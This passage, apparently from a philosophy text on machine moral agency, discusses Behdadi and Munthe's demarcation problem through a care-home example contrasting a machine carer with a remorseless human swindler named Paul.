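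Behdadi and Munthe acknowledge another difficulty, which they call the demarcation problem. Any rule that keeps machines out of our moral practices may also exclude some people, and broadening it to include them may let in some machines. Suppose the home held carers responsible only if they were capable of remorse. This would exclude the machine, but also a carer like Paul, the swindler who knew that cheating a widow was wrong and felt no reluctance to do it again. Rosa's family would want to hold him responsible if he stole from her. If the home instead held responsible anyone who could explain what was wrong with an act and change in response to criticism, it could include Paul but would also have to include the machine.
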